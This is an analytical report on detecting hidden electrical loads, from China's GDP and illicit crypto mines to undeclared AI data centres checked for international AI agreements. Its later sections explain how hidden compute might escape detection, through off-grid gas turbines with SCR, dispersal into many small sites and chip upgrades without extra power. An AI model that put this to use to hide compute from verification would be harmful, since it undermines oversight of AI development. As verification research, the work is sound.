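To estimate growth in output from electricity data, an analyst has to make an assumption about intensity, the electricity used per dollar of output. A change in the mix of industries can by itself change intensity by several per cent in a year. Suppose a country's factories produce $400 billion a year using 1 kWh per dollar, and its services produce $600 billion using 0.2 kWh per dollar.

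| What grows | GDP | Electricity use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factories by 1%, services by 8% | +5.2% | +2.6% |
| Factories by 8%, services by 1% | +3.8% | +6.4% |

Electricity use grows more than twice as fast in the second case, although the economy grows more slowly.

Efficiency, prices and weather also affect electricity demand. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* attributes 15 years of flat or falling demand in many advanced economies to more efficient equipment and industrial restructuring. In the European Union, industrial consumption fell by about 6% in both 2022 and 2023, when the energy crisis led energy-intensive plants to cut production. Output did fall at those plants, but their share of electricity use is far larger than their share of GDP. India's demand grew by only 1.4% in 2025, after four years above 6%, largely because an early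 monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning and irrigation pumps.

Electrification raises the amount of electricity used per unit of economic output. When a driver replaces a petrol car with an electric one, electricity use rises but output need not. Electricity's share of China's final energy use has doubled since 2005, to more than 27%. EUCI's *Global electricity demand set to surge in the next three years* quotes the IEA's finding that China's electricity use has grown faster than its economy since 2020. An analyst who assumed that the economy still grew as fast as electricity use would overestimate China's economic growth.

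### Li Keqiang's three indicators

Economists have argued more about using electricity to check official growth figures in China than anywhere else. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he watched electricity, rail freight and bank lending instead, according to a diplomatic cable later published by WikiLeaks. The Economist's *How to measure China's true economic growth* describes how the newspaper combined the three indicators into a "Li Keqiang index".

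Doubts about China's official GDP figures predate the index. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, cite Rawski's 2001 argument that the economy might have grown by 2% a year or less between 1997 and 2001, compared with an official 7.1%. He pointed out that energy use fell 12.8% from 1997 to 2000 while official GDP rose 24.7%. But China's imports rose about 70% between 1997 and 2001, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly stagnant economy.

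In *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures* (2013), Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel tested whether the slowdown of 2012 was worse than China reported. They combined Li's three indicators into one index, measured how it had moved with GDP from 2000 to late 2009, and used that relationship to predict growth through 2012. The prediction was slightly below official growth in the third quarter of 2012 and above it in the fourth. An index of five other indicators, including air travel and new floor space, gave a similar result. They note that the test could not detect whether China had always overstated growth by the same amount, because the estimated relationship would include the error.

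Clark and colleagues used night lights to decide how much weight to give each of Li's three indicators. They regressed the lights of 27 provinces or groups of provinces on the indicators for 2004 to 2013. If errors in the lights are unrelated to errors in the indicators, the coefficients are proportional to the best weights. Bank loans received well over half the weight and rail freight well under a third.

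The weights matter because electricity use and freight weakened in 2015 while lending kept growing. Suppose, in round numbers, that electricity use is flat, freight falls by 10% and loans grow by 14%. Equal weights give average growth of 1.3%, while weights of 30% on electricity, 10% on freight and 60% on loans give 7.4%. Clark and colleagues concluded that growth in late 2015 was slightly higher than the official rate. One private index showed growth of about 3% in the third quarter, when the official figure was 6.9%.

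That conclusion depends heavily on bank lending, which can rise just as output weakens if a government tells banks to lend more in a slowdown. Clark and colleagues set the scale of their index by fitting it to official growth up to 2012, so their index would also reproduce a constant exaggeration in the official figures.

*Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider set of data, including retail sales, property and other countries' exports to China. Its measure of growth fell by 5 percentage points from early 2014 to early 2015 and then recovered, while official growth barely moved. Since 2020 the two measures have been close, at about 5% in recent quarters. But the method takes the long-run trend from official GDP and uses the other data only to estimate fluctuations around it, so the paper is good evidence that the official figures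 were once too smooth but much weaker evidence that 5% is the right level.

Estimates of China's GDP growth in 2025 differ widely. The official figure is 5.0%. The Bank of Finland's estimate, quoted in Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives*, is about a percentage point lower, and Rhodium Group's *China's Economy Rightsizing 2025 Looking Ahead to 2026* (2025) puts growth below 3%.

Electricity data do not settle how fast Chinese output grew, because the estimate depends on the assumed ratio of electricity growth to output growth. By the IEA's figures, Chinese electricity demand grew by 7.0% in 2024 and 5.1% in 2025. If output grew as fast as electricity use, it grew by 5.1% in 2025. If electricity use grew 1.4 times as fast as output, as the official figures imply for 2024, output grew by 3.6%. The difference between these two estimates is almost as large as the difference between the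 growth rates in dispute. Wood Mackenzie's *China economic focus June 2025* (2025) attributes a mismatch between power use and reported growth early in 2025 to a shift away from power-intensive sectors, which would justify a higher estimate of output growth.

### The grid balance

A utility looking for a hidden load doesn't need to know anything about GDP. The electricity that enters its grid has to go somewhere:

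unaccounted-for electricity = generation + imports − exports − metered use − technical losses

Technical losses are the heat that wires and transformers give off. The rest comes from theft, faulty meters, billing mistakes or an error in one of the other terms.

A grid that supplies 1,000 TWh a year averages 114 GW over 8,760 hours. If technical losses are 6% of the supply, with an uncertainty of half a percentage point, that uncertainty is 5 TWh a year, or about 570 MW. By the three-times rule, an unmetered load would have to reach about 1,700 MW to be distinguishable from it.

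Losses are uncertain because operators calculate most of them instead of measuring them. The heat lost in a wire is the square of the current times the resistance, so the total depends on when customers use power as well as how much they use. A line that runs at full load for half the day and carries nothing for the rest loses twice as much as one that carries the same energy at a steady rate. Utilities add further error when they read customers' meters on different days.

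The utility can calculate the same balance for a much smaller area using meters at substations, where the voltage steps down to supply a district. The percentage error may be larger there because fewer individual errors cancel, so the table gives two values.

| Area | Average load | Error of 0.5% | Error of 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National grid | 114,000 MW | 570 MW | 2,300 MW |
| Region | 5,000 MW | 25 MW | 100 MW |
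| Substation | 100 MW | 0.5 MW | 2 MW |
| Street transformer | 0.5 MW | 2.5 kW | 10 kW |

With the three-times rule, the detection floor at a substation is between 1.5 and 6 MW. The example grid would have about 1,140 substations of this size, so only one or two would exceed the threshold by chance. A utility can easily inspect two substations, whereas a thermal search of the same country would produce thousands of false alarms.

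Hourly readings help to separate theft from losses, because losses rise with the square of the load and many hidden loads are constant:

gap = a + b × load²

Suppose a substation supplies 100 MW in the evening and 50 MW at night, and customers' meters record 5 MW less than that in the evening and 2.75 MW less at night. Losses in the wires grow with the square of the power supplied, P, so the missing power is a + bP², where a is a constant draw. Solving for the two times gives b = 0.0003 per MW and a = 2 MW. The wires lose 3 MW in the evening and 0.75 MW at night, and something else draws 2 MW all the time. Transformers, which lose some power whenever they are on, account for a little of that, but most of it is probably an unmetered load.

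None of this reveals a customer who pays for all the electricity it uses. A data centre registered as a cold store leaves no gap in the balance, and the only clue in the utility's records is its pattern of demand. As *How to Catch a GPU* explains, AI data centres draw a high, flat load, but so do smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an estimated capacity of 10,275 MW. A utility would notice a new 10 MW customer, but it could not tell from the meter what the customer was doing.

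### Illicit cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines show how large hidden loads can become. The machines fit into almost any building and are most profitable where electricity is cheap or stolen.

Iran is the best-documented case. Its state power company, Tavanir, estimated in July 2025 that cryptocurrency mining used nearly 2,000 MW, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). Tavanir put this at about 5% of national consumption, which implies a total of about 40,000 MW. The same load is less than 3% of the summer peak, which exceeds 70,000 MW.

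An internet outage that year, linked to the conflict with Israel, supports the estimate. National demand fell by 2,400 MW during the outage, and Tavanir attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal machines shutting down. That is about 2.7 kW per machine, within the normal range of 2 to 3.5 kW. But a war also closes shops and factories, so mining probably does not explain the whole fall. Tavanir may also have calculated the number of machines from the fall in demand, in which case the number is not independent evidence.

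Ynet's *The black market drain* reports that some Iranian miners bypass the meter and others use subsidised household, farm or factory connections. Bypassing the meter creates unaccounted-for electricity. If a miner uses a metered farm connection, the statistics record the electricity as farm consumption.

Naharnet (2024) reports that miners also divide their machines among several apartments. The 26 mines that inspectors closed in Alborz province between March and June 2025 contained 168 machines, an average of six or seven each. A mine of that size draws about 20 kW, so it would take about 100,000 such mines to use 2,000 MW. An aluminium smelter could not be hidden this way, because its cells have to be in one place.

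Inspectors look for high consumption and for security cameras on supposedly empty buildings. Tavanir pays up to 200 million tomans (about $2,300) for tips. In Ahvaz, residents had complained of voltage drops before officials seized 108 machines from an abandoned factory. The machines drew about 0.3 MW, little more than one American supermarket uses.

Seizures have removed only part of the load. Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* reports that the confiscated machines had used about 800 MW, while another 700,000 were still drawing around 2,000 MW. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, says officials blamed unregistered mines for a 7% rise in national consumption as early as mid-2019. It also mentions machines in government offices and in mosques with free or very cheap electricity, presumably with the knowledge of someone in charge.

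Combs (2026) reports in *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* that rewards for tips were still on offer in June 2026. In December, members of parliament amended the law to make mining without a permit illegal, according to the Russian news report *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). The hidden load has therefore lasted more than seven years, although the utility knows roughly how large it is and wants to remove it.

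In China, the evidence of hidden bitcoin mining came from internet addresses, not from grid data. The central government banned mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates miners' locations from the internet addresses they use, put China's share of world bitcoin mining at zero that July and August, but at about a fifth from September to the following January. Many miners had probably disguised their addresses, because that many machines are unlikely to have stopped and restarted so quickly. If the world's bitcoin miners drew 10 to 15 GW at the time, a fifth was 2 to 3 GW, or about 0.3% of China's average demand, which is too little to stand out in the national electricity balance. The industry tracker Hashrate Index still put China's share at about 14% in late 2025.

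Nobody has published a breakdown of how these Chinese mines get their power. A mine drawing tens of megawatts is hard to run without the local power company knowing, so local officials or suppliers probably tolerated many of the larger ones. Substation meters would make little difference at those sites, because the people who read the meters already know about the mines.

Malaysian cryptocurrency miners more often steal electricity by bypassing the utility's meters. Tenaga Nasional, the main power company, attributed losses of 4.6 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion) between 2020 and August 2025 to mining at 13,827 premises. At 0.4 to 0.5 ringgit per kWh, those losses equal 9 to 12 TWh, or an average of about 200 MW. This estimate includes only the thefts that the company found. The company has a strong financial reason to look for these thefts, but it has not ended them in more than five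 years.

### The Urals grid in a photograph

CIA analysts in the 1950s had to estimate hidden loads without help from the utility. The output of a Soviet uranium enrichment plant was proportional to the power it used, but the authorities treated electricity supply in the Urals as secret. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how one analyst overcame the censorship.

In August 1958 Charles Reeves found a photograph of the Sverdlovsk grid control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. He had once controlled Boston's power supply from a similar room. The board on the wall was a diagram of the region's power stations, substations and transmission lines. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the picture.

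Reeves started with the panels he could identify. He recognised one as the Kama hydroelectric station because its lines connected as they did in a diagram from a Soviet trade journal. He then identified the substation at the other end from published reports of two lines from Kama to Sverdlovsk. Two other panels had five and eight symbols, which matched the numbers of generators that British visitors had reported at two power stations in 1957.

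Soviet publications described one line as running to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph did not show it arriving there. An anniversary book on the Urals grid gave the line's length as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway, and the measurement ended at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of a gaseous diffusion plant.

The photograph showed the layout, but most of the evidence came from other sources. Lowenhaupt lists 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Camera balloons had also photographed the routes of power lines through the forest. After the first identifications, Reeves took another five months to work out the rest of the board and what it implied. He then used the generating stations and the ten lines serving Verkh-Neyvinsk to estimate how much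 power it received.

| Site | Estimate, April 1959 | What U-2 spy planes photographed in July 1959 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verkh-Neyvinsk (uranium enrichment) | 1,000 MW ± 15% | Implied that the estimate was about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym (plutonium) | 150 MW ± 30% | Nothing, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura (purpose unknown) | Up to 100 MW | Substations as predicted, at a nuclear weapons factory and store |

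This result is impressive, though the U-2 figure was itself an estimate from photographs, not a meter reading. Even good photographs took a lot of work to interpret. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls that pictures of an atomic plant, which he had expected to be self-explanatory, took specialists months to understand.

The diffusion plant was also an exceptionally large target. CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961), which used satellite photographs to plot the region's power lines, put generating capacity in the Urals at about 6,500 MW. The plant used about a seventh of that. Modern centrifuges need only about a fiftieth as much electricity as diffusion, well below Bernstein's estimate of a tenth, so a modern centrifuge plant with the same output would draw about 20 MW. The method could have missed such a plant, because the 15% margin on Reeves's estimate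 is 150 MW.

### When the state controls the figures

Power lines are much easier to photograph now than in 1958. The lines and substations at a known site limit how much power it can take from the grid, but they do not show how much it is taking. An outsider usually depends on the utility for that figure, and in a closed state the utility answers to the government.

Officials can hide a load in the national figures by leaving it out or by listing it under another heading. China's electricity demand in 2025 was about 9,500 TWh, an average of 1,080 GW. That average grew by roughly 53 GW that year, or about a gigawatt a week. Hiding a 1 GW site would mean changing the total by only 0.1%. Published totals differ by much more than that even without deception. The IEA report on the Age of Electricity gives world demand in 2025 as 28,200 TWh, whereas the later IEA report on energy price shocks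 gives 28,600 TWh. The difference equals 46 GW of constant demand, and revisions or definitions could easily account for it.

Leaving a load out of the statistics is riskier than listing it as something else, because other records may contradict the omission. To hide a site that runs on coal power, officials would also have to change the figures for generation and coal deliveries. They would not have to do this if they listed the site as a cement works or a group of farms. Official figures do sometimes contradict each other. According to Clark and colleagues, the GDP figures of China's provinces added up to 5.6% more than the national figure on average, which shows that at least one set of figures was wrong but not which one.

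Foreign records are more useful because the state cannot edit them. Fernald and colleagues compared China's reported growth with trade data from the United States, the European Union and Japan, which together buy about half of China's exports. The trade data were roughly consistent with the reported slowdown in 2012, although some prediction errors were large. CSIS's *Measurement Muddle* describes analysts using trading partners' records, satellite images and ship locations to follow Russia's oil trade. For a hidden industry, records of imported equipment such as turbines, transformers or computer chips would be more useful than trade totals, unless the country makes that equipment itself.

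### On-site generation

A plant that generates all its own power adds neither demand nor supply to the grid, so even perfect meters at every substation would show no gap between the two. If a site uses 1 GW, generates 800 MW of it and buys the rest, the utility's records show a 200 MW customer. *How to Catch a GPU* describes off-grid generation as a relatively simple way to hide a data centre of any size, and notes that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power may make this practice normal.

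On-site generation also makes electricity a worse measure of output. If companies that use 1% of the power on the 1,000 TWh grid switch to their own turbines, recorded demand falls by 10 TWh even though production has not changed. An analyst could mistake the drop for a mild recession. National statistics that include private generators avoid this error, but only if the owners report accurately.

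The fuel may still leave a record. The first section's 100 MW data centre with its own turbines burns 250 MW of gas, or about 600,000 cubic metres a day. A pipeline company can compare its deliveries with its sales, as a power company does. If the site burned coal instead, it would need nearly 1,000 tonnes a day, which would be hard to deliver unnoticed. Turbines without exhaust treatment may also produce a detectable NO2 plume. A site beside a gas field could avoid the pipeline records, and one with solar panels or a reactor would need no regular fuel deliveries.

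Many sites with their own generators keep a grid connection for emergencies. If the turbines at a 100 MW site failed, its load would suddenly appear at one substation, and the utility would almost certainly notice. An operator can avoid this by installing spare turbines instead of connecting to the grid.

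## How large a hidden industry could be, worked from 1 MW to 10 GW

The size at which a plant becomes detectable depends on where its power comes from and where its heat goes, so no single threshold in megawatts covers every case. We therefore check five examples against each detection method: single sites drawing 1 MW, 10 MW, 100 MW and 1 GW, and an industry drawing 10 GW across 1,000 sites of 10 MW each.

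### Five cases and their signals

Suppose every site is a data centre or something similar that runs constantly and turns all its electricity into heat. Each has a modern insulated roof and no exposed flames, and uses a thousandth of its power for outdoor lamps on otherwise dark ground. It either buys power from the grid or runs its own gas turbines. In the table, "yes" means the signal exceeds the detection floor, not that anyone would know what the site was.

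| Signal | Supply | 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW | 1,000 sites of 10 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outdoor lamps | Either | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, each |
| Flames or molten metal | Either | No | No | No | No | No |
| Warm roof | Either | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cooling equipment in sharp images | Either | Unlikely | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Warm cooling water | Either | No | Small pond only | Pond or slow lake | All but large rivers | Small ponds only |
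| NO2, turbines without SCR | Gas | No | No | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| NO2, turbines with SCR | Gas | No | No | No | No | No |
| CO2 | Gas | No | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Gap in a substation's balance | Grid | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, each |
| Gap in a national balance | Grid | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The last two rows assume that no meter records the load. A site that pays for its power leaves no gap between supply and metered use, whatever its size, but the utility knows it as a customer.

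Most of the entries are calculated. The entries for roofs, water, CO2 and the electricity balances use formulas with assumed round figures, and some could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The lamp entries are also calculated, with one field test of portable lamps as a rough check. Observations of data centres support only the cooling-equipment entries and the "yes" for NO2 at 1 GW, which matches what two teams measured at Southaven. The "unlikely" for NO2 at 100 MW is extrapolated from that site.

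Some rows would change for a different industry or building. A 100 MW furnace that radiated 1% of its power from surfaces at 1,400 K would emit 1 MW, well above the 0.23 MW floor for sources at that temperature. An old, thinly insulated building could have a roof warm enough to detect at 10 MW.

A grid-fed data centre that grows from 10 MW to 1 GW produces few new signals. Its cooling equipment becomes unmistakable and warm water becomes detectable in more places, but the roof gets no warmer. A data centre that generates its power from gas on site also produces a detectable exhaust plume once it reaches somewhere between 100 MW and 1 GW, provided its turbines lack selective catalytic reduction (SCR).

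The dispersed industry is harder to detect than its total size suggests. Without SCR, its turbines would emit about 4,600 kg of NOx an hour at the lower of the two Southaven emission factors. That is more than the large power plant near Riyadh emits, but each site would emit less than 5 kg an hour. An unmetered 10 GW would be obvious on a national grid averaging 114 GW. But if the same sites paid for their electricity and were spread around the world, they would account for 0.3% of world electricity use. Two recent IEA figures for world demand in 2025 differ by more than four times that amount.

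### Recognising an undeclared plant

A lit pixel, a warm pond or a steady electrical load shows that something is using energy. Before calling it an undeclared plant, an analyst has to identify it and establish that nobody has declared it. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres that it had not known about, although all of them were clearly visible from above.

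Epoch AI identifies data centres by cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, taken together. The Federation of American Scientists adds that an equally large building with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Each clue is weak on its own, because hospitals also have chillers and backup generators, and many factories have their own substations.

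Cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a large bank of towers beside a building that small would look odd. At 1 MW, a data centre can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hotel or a supermarket.

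The evidence for putting the change at 10 MW is thin. It comes from Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which identified every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its figure rests on this single analysis and that more effort might find smaller sites.

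### Base rates and false alarms

When hidden plants are rare, even a good test flags mostly innocent sites. Suppose that 1,000 buildings look alike from above and one of them houses an undeclared plant. A test that is 90% sensitive has a 90% chance of flagging that building. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the others, it produces about 50 false alarms. The chance that any particular flagged building is the hidden plant is:

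0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05 × 999) = 1.8%

The test is still useful to an inspector because it shortens the list from 1,000 buildings to about 51, with a 90% chance that the right one is still on it. But a government that accused the owner of a flagged building on this evidence alone would be wrong 98% of the time. For a flagged building to have an even chance of being the right one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

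The number of similar buildings depends strongly on size. *How to Catch a GPU* quotes Pilz and Heim's estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 5% false-alarm rate would give 17 to 66 false alarms among sites above 10 MW and 500 to 1,500 among all sites above 0.1 MW. The range for the larger sites is a 70% confidence interval, and Pilz and Heim think it is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites.

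These counts are only a rough guide to the number of false alarms in a real search. An agency with a register of declared data centres could rule out most of the sites counted before it started. That would leave the cold stores, factories and offices that resemble data centres but are not on the register, and there are far more of those. If 3% of a million smaller commercial buildings have cooling towers, searching for cooling towers alone would leave 30,000 candidates, although few would have enough towers for 10 MW.

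At 1 GW, false alarms are hardly a problem. Sites this large are easier to recognise, partly because so few innocent sites are the same size. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists has about 1 GW of computing equipment, and few factories of any kind use as much power as the Tomago smelter. If a country had 20 sites of that size, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce one false alarm, and an analyst could investigate all 20.

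### Combining signals

A second test can remove many of the false alarms from the first. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a site is hidden divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after a positive test = odds before × sensitivity / false-alarm rate

The starting odds are 1 to 999, and each positive result multiplies them by 18, given 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. The table assumes tests of equal quality with independent errors, and counts a site only if every test flags it.

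| Tests that must all agree | Chance of flagging the hidden site | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 81% | 2.5 | 24% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.12 | 85% |

Requiring all three mediocre tests to flag a site therefore gives much better evidence than relying on one, but makes missing the plant more likely. An agency that worries more about misses could investigate every site flagged by at least one of two tests. It would have a 99% chance of including the hidden plant, but would have to check about 97 innocent sites as well.

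Everything in the table depends on the errors being independent. *How to Catch a GPU* treats satellite images and electricity records as independent channels. The instruments are independent, but some buildings can cause errors in both channels. A cold store, for example, has chillers on the outside and draws power day and night, so it can mislead both an analyst of images and an analyst of electricity records.

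Suppose 25 of the 50 innocent sites are cold stores that trigger every test. A second test then leaves about 26 false alarms instead of 2.5, and a third leaves 25. After two tests, the chance that a flagged site is the hidden plant is only 3%. The third test lowers that chance slightly, because it removes almost no innocent sites and might miss the plant. A different kind of evidence, such as a delivery record or a visit, would then help more than another sensor.

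Misses can share a cause too. If two optical satellites each have a 10% chance of missing a site and the errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. But if cloud that lasts all season causes most misses, both miss it nearly 10% of the time, and a third would not help much.

Two methods tend to work best together when one detects what the other misses. A site absent from the utility's records must get its power some other way, which makes exhaust, fuel deliveries or a large area of solar panels more likely. Checking utility records and exhaust together is therefore more useful than the detection limit of either method suggests, though the pair would still miss a gas-fired site with clean exhaust.

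### One large site or a thousand small ones

Dividing an industry into small units makes each one harder to recognise but gives investigators more chances to find one. Suppose each 10 MW site has a 1% chance of being exposed each year, whether by a satellite, an inspector or a resentful employee. A single site would probably stay hidden for decades, but with 1,000 sites, ten would be exposed each year on average. The chance of a year with no exposures would be about 1 in 23,000.

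Random inspections also work better against a dispersed industry. If 1,000 of 30,000 similar buildings are hidden sites, inspectors who visit 300 at random should find about ten. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 1,000 sites, with a typical error of about 300. If there is only one hidden site among the 30,000 buildings, the same 300 visits have a 1% chance of finding it.

A dispersed 10 GW industry could hide most of its sites for a long time, but probably not its existence. Iran's utility, for example, knows roughly how much power unlicensed cryptocurrency mines use but has not found most of them. This conclusion is weaker where the people most likely to notice a site share in its profits or are afraid to report it, because their silence would protect many sites at once.

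### How much an open catalogue covers

Epoch AI's catalogue gives some idea of how much outsiders can find when most owners are not trying to hide their sites. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 the share had reached 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 it was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

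Much of that increase reflects a larger research effort. The share also understates what a determined search could find, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. But its researchers could use press releases, building permits and owners' announcements. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites were in China, and attributes this to what open sources can verify, not to where companies are building.

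A hidden 10 GW would fit well within the uncertainty about the world's total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at 96 sites has a combined capacity of 15.1 GW. If those sites represent 46% of the world's total, about 18 GW lies outside the catalogue, with a 90% interval of 4 to 35 GW. These figures are rough because the percentage measures computing, not power, and older chips need more power for the same work. Nearly all of the missing capacity probably belongs to ordinary companies whose sites Epoch AI has not yet listed.

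Records of chip sales set a tighter limit. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, researchers could probably trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. At the paper's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 chips, this suggests a limit of roughly 1 GW for hidden AI computing, whether in one place or many. Newer chips draw more power than the H100 behind that figure, so the limit could be higher. There is no comparable limit for an industry that uses ordinary motors and furnaces.

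### Growth

A site that starts at 10 MW has to grow a hundredfold to reach 1 GW, which takes 6.6 doublings. Whether analysts notice in time depends on how the doubling time compares with the time they need to collect and study clear images. At Southaven, lowering the NO2 floor to about 100 kg/h took four months of data. With two more months for analysis and checking, the delay is six months.

| Doubling time | Time from 10 MW to 1 GW | Growth during a six-month delay |
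| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 6.6 months | 64 times |
| 10 months | 5.5 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 1.4 times |
| 3 years | 20 years | 1.1 times |

If a site's power use doubled every month, a finding that it used 100 MW would be badly out of date by the time it was reported, because the site would pass 1 GW in little more than three months. If its power use doubled every year, the same finding would be low by a factor of 1.4 after about six months, which is no worse than the typical error in Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment.

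The ten-month row uses Epoch AI's finding that the power record for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Individual sites can grow faster than the record, and Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build.

A site that starts as empty land could not plausibly keep doubling every month, because construction takes too long. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A satellite that gets one clear image a month would photograph the site 18 to 30 times before the servers gave off any heat. Growth can be faster where the buildings already exist and the owner only has to fill them with equipment. Little would then change outside except, perhaps, the number of cooling units.

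Gaps between images matter more when growth is fast. Globaia notes that a site's capacity between two satellite passes, for example in June and November, is estimated by drawing a straight line between them. That line would be nearly right for a site that doubled every year, since it would grow by only a third in those five months. If the site doubled every month, it would grow 32-fold, and the line would be badly wrong for most of the period.

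Slow growth gives analysts more time but is harder to detect. A site that doubles every three years grows by about 2% a month. If each power estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, it would take about a year and a half for the growth to exceed the error. Analysts could detect it sooner, because an error in the assumed capacity of a fan affects every estimate of the same site equally and cancels when they compare dates. Counting new cooling units avoids most of the problem.

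In computing, output can also grow without using more power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that regularly replaced its chips would do about 100 times as much computing after ten years and still draw 10 MW. None of the methods in the table would detect that growth.

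### What the verification papers conclude

The most direct judgements of how far images and power records can reveal undeclared computing come from researchers who study how to verify agreements on AI. In an early paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) called infrared imaging "particularly promising" because computing gives off so much heat, but suggested that coarse measurements of electricity use might reveal only large violations. Their caution about electricity has held up better than their optimism about infrared imaging, because so little of a data centre's heat has to pass through its roof.

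Later papers put more weight on chips and people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes use, and judges this too little for a search based on power to find. It says that looking for data centres might work above 50,000 chips, or about 60 MW at the same power per chip. Even at that size, it favours tracking the chips, because fewer than 20 factories make them.

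That figure is six times the 10 MW limit in *How to Catch a GPU*, but the two papers describe different situations. The 10 MW limit applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide. For sites that are actively hidden, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that investigators could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, which would draw about 10 to 100 MW, a range that includes the 60 MW figure. Neither number comes from a trial against someone trying to avoid detection, and *How to Catch a GPU* names this as a gap in its analysis.

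*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives images the smallest role. It proposes six layers of verification that it calls largely independent: security features in chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters inside data centres, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. It lists satellite and infrared images separately, with 14 other supplements that are too limited or too easy to defeat to serve as a layer on their own.

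If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation and their errors were independent, all six would miss it once in 64 times. But whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If these two layers always succeeded or failed together, all six would miss it once in 32 times.

The same paper argues that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the route with the lowest risk. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 30% at undeclared ones, a careful violator would build an undeclared data centre, and the system's real success rate would be close to 30%. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the search for hidden sites is likely to fail first as violations require less computing.

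The papers are more positive about known sites. A good example is xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, whose location everyone involved already knew. In April 2025 a specially commissioned flight photographed 35 gas turbines there, although the company had been offered permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

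The papers agree on the main points: large sites are much easier to find than small ones, images are best used to choose places for inspection, and electricity records are of little use without the utility's help. This agreement should count for less than agreement among independent studies, because the later papers cite the earlier ones and several rely on the same count of data centres by Pilz and Heim. An error in that count would affect every paper that uses it.
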